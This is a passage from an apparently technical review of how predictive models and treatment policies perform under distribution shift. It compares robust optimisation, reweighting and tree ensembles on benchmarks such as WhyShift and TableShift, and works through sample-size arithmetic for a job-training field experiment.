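Moving between regions reduced performance by less than 3 points in all three regional tasks, which suggests that the dramatic moves in WhyShift's main examples are not typical. Some of the larger losses occur when the test population differs in a characteristic that may be among the inputs, such as disability. If the records contain nobody with that characteristic, the problem is a lack of overlap, which neither reweighting nor a robust set based on density ratios can fix.

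No method consistently outperformed the ordinary methods. Some robust methods lost less accuracy between populations, but they were less accurate in the historical population. A smaller drop is therefore not necessarily an improvement. For example, a model that falls from 74% to 69% loses less than one that falls from 80% to 70%, but it is less accurate in both populations.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found that robust methods with CVaR and chi-squared uncertainty sets were competitive in three of their seven cases, including the constructed covariate shift, and did worse in the others. The robust methods' rankings varied greatly between cases and depended heavily on tuning. In the 2025 revision, which covers 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, robust methods did no better than ordinary training. The choice of model and its tuning mattered more than the type or size of the uncertainty set.

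This last finding makes the earlier rankings harder to interpret. Both WhyShift and TableShift applied robust training to neural networks, while the strongest models with ordinary training were ensembles of decision trees. A robust network might perform worse than the trees because networks suit the data less well, even if robust training improved the network. Isolating the effect of robust training requires comparing the same network with and without it.

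#### Whether historical accuracy predicts future accuracy

Gardner and colleagues also found that methods and tasks with higher accuracy on historical data had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of 0.81. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on three of the TableShift datasets, this relationship extends to nine newer models, which learn from many datasets before they are applied to a new one.

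Liu, Wang and colleagues compared methods within a single change of population and found a much weaker relationship. Historical accuracy explained 84% of the variation in future accuracy for the constructed covariate shift, but only 19% for California to Puerto Rico and 4% for California to Oregon. The results are compatible because Gardner and colleagues pooled different tasks. Some outcomes are easy to predict in every population, which produces a correlation across tasks even if historical accuracy is a poor guide to the best method for one task. A lender choosing between models for one new market faces the situation Liu, Wang and colleagues studied.

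In TableShift, historical accuracy and the change in the frequency of outcomes together explained 99% of the variation in test accuracy. Covariate shift can also change the frequency of outcomes, so this does not show that label shift was the cause. For example, if a lender's new applicants have lower incomes but people on a given income repay as before, the shift is purely covariate, yet defaults become more common.

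### What a few future outcomes add

Liu, Wang and colleagues used outcomes from Puerto Rico to choose the models' settings, which improved both robust methods and ordinary tree-based models there. Choosing settings by performance on different groups within California made no significant difference. Mo and colleagues likewise used a small target sample to choose the size of an uncertainty set. But the gain for ordinary models in the Puerto Rico case suggests that much of the benefit comes from the target sample and not from robust optimisation.

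Whose outcomes the analyst collects also matters. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data, accuracy improved more if they chose people from the groups with the largest concept shift than if they chose at random. They first needed some outcomes from Puerto Rico to find those groups.

Zeng and colleagues instead wrote each record as a list of short sentences, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and trained a small neural network on the result. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for missing inputs. They compared this approach with methods that use the original table, including boosted trees and five kinds of robust optimisation, and counted only cases in which the best method led by more than 1 point.

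| Dataset | Cases in which the text-based network was best | After further training on 32 future outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moving house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

For health insurance, further training raised performance by an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550 moves and 5.4 points in the 500 worst cases. The gains were larger where concept shift was stronger. Even the network without further training used 32 future outcomes to choose its settings, so the middle column shows a model that already had some information about the new population.

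Correcting a policy usually takes far more known outcomes than correcting a prediction. Thirty-two outcomes can correct a prediction of who has health insurance, because each one shows directly whether the prediction was right. The job-training agency has to estimate the effect of training by comparing trained people with untrained people. If it trains 16 people and leaves 16 untrained, its estimate of the average effect has a standard error of about 3.5, which is larger than any group's true effect.

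### The defence of the corrections

Defenders of reweighting and inputs-only robust optimisation can reply that most of these benchmarks contain concept shift, which the methods are not meant to fix. The evidence supports this reply for reweighting, which raised accuracy by 11 points on a covariate shift that Cai and colleagues constructed, and which has barely been tested on the benchmarks with large concept shifts.

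The reply is weaker for the robust methods in the benchmarks. Cai and colleagues point out that most work on robust optimisation lets inputs and outcomes change together. Robust methods that give more weight to badly predicted records, whatever their inputs, are meant to protect against some concept shift as well. These methods were competitive under the constructed age shift, which was a favourable test because changed outcomes accounted for none of the fall in performance. But Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that existing robust methods remain severely affected by covariate shift.

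*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives a theoretical defence of robust training with a transport set. It derives upper limits on the error in the future population, and the terms that depend on the shift are more favourable for robust training than for ordinary training. But a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller actual error, and the paper describes the advantage as potential.

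A similar dispute concerns causal prediction, which aims to use only inputs whose relation to the outcome should stay the same everywhere. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) found no practical way to use such methods to improve predictions in new populations. It accepts that the theory is correct but argues that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data, and that proponents should now provide real datasets where the methods succeed. It would be reasonable to ask the same of proponents of robust optimisation, while reweighting first needs more tests on natural shifts with future inputs.

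### The thinner evidence on policies

Almost all of this evidence concerns predictors, and a less accurate predictor does not always lead to a worse policy. A recession that lowers everyone's earnings equally, with or without job training, makes predictions less accurate but leaves the best training policy unchanged. Conversely, if training stops helping a small group, average accuracy may hardly change even though the agency should stop training that group.

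Experiments on policies have mostly used simulated responses or existing data. Kato and colleagues turned classification datasets into decision problems, and Mandal simulated people in a welfare-to-work programme. Mo and colleagues used data from real patients in an HIV trial, but they did not use their corrected rules to choose anyone's treatment.

A more recent simulation also gives little support to the idea that a robust objective protects best. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) compares a rule trained on a CVaR-type objective with one that first estimates the whole distribution of outcomes for each kind of patient. The second approach was consistently more stable under both covariate shift and a change in the noise. In the covariate shift, 30% of the values of each training input came from a distribution with many extreme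 values, which were absent from the test data. The test-to-training density ratio for a single input therefore never exceeds 1.43, which makes the shift easy in terms of overlap. It mainly tests whether a method can ignore extreme cases that will not recur.

A field test would randomly assign future cases to an ordinary policy or a corrected one and compare the outcomes. Suppose the employment agency tests "offer to all" against "long only", whose values differ by 1.0. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the agency would need about 3,100 applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

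The agency can save effort by randomising only the short-term and medium-term unemployed, since everyone else would be trained under either policy. The average difference across the short-term and medium-term groups is about 1.4, so about 1,500 people from them would be enough. They make up 70% of future applicants, so the agency would have to wait for about 2,200 applicants. If it also recorded how long each person had been unemployed, it could use the same experiment to check whether the effects of training had changed within the two groups, although the estimates for the short-term unemployed would be imprecise because so few of them would apply.
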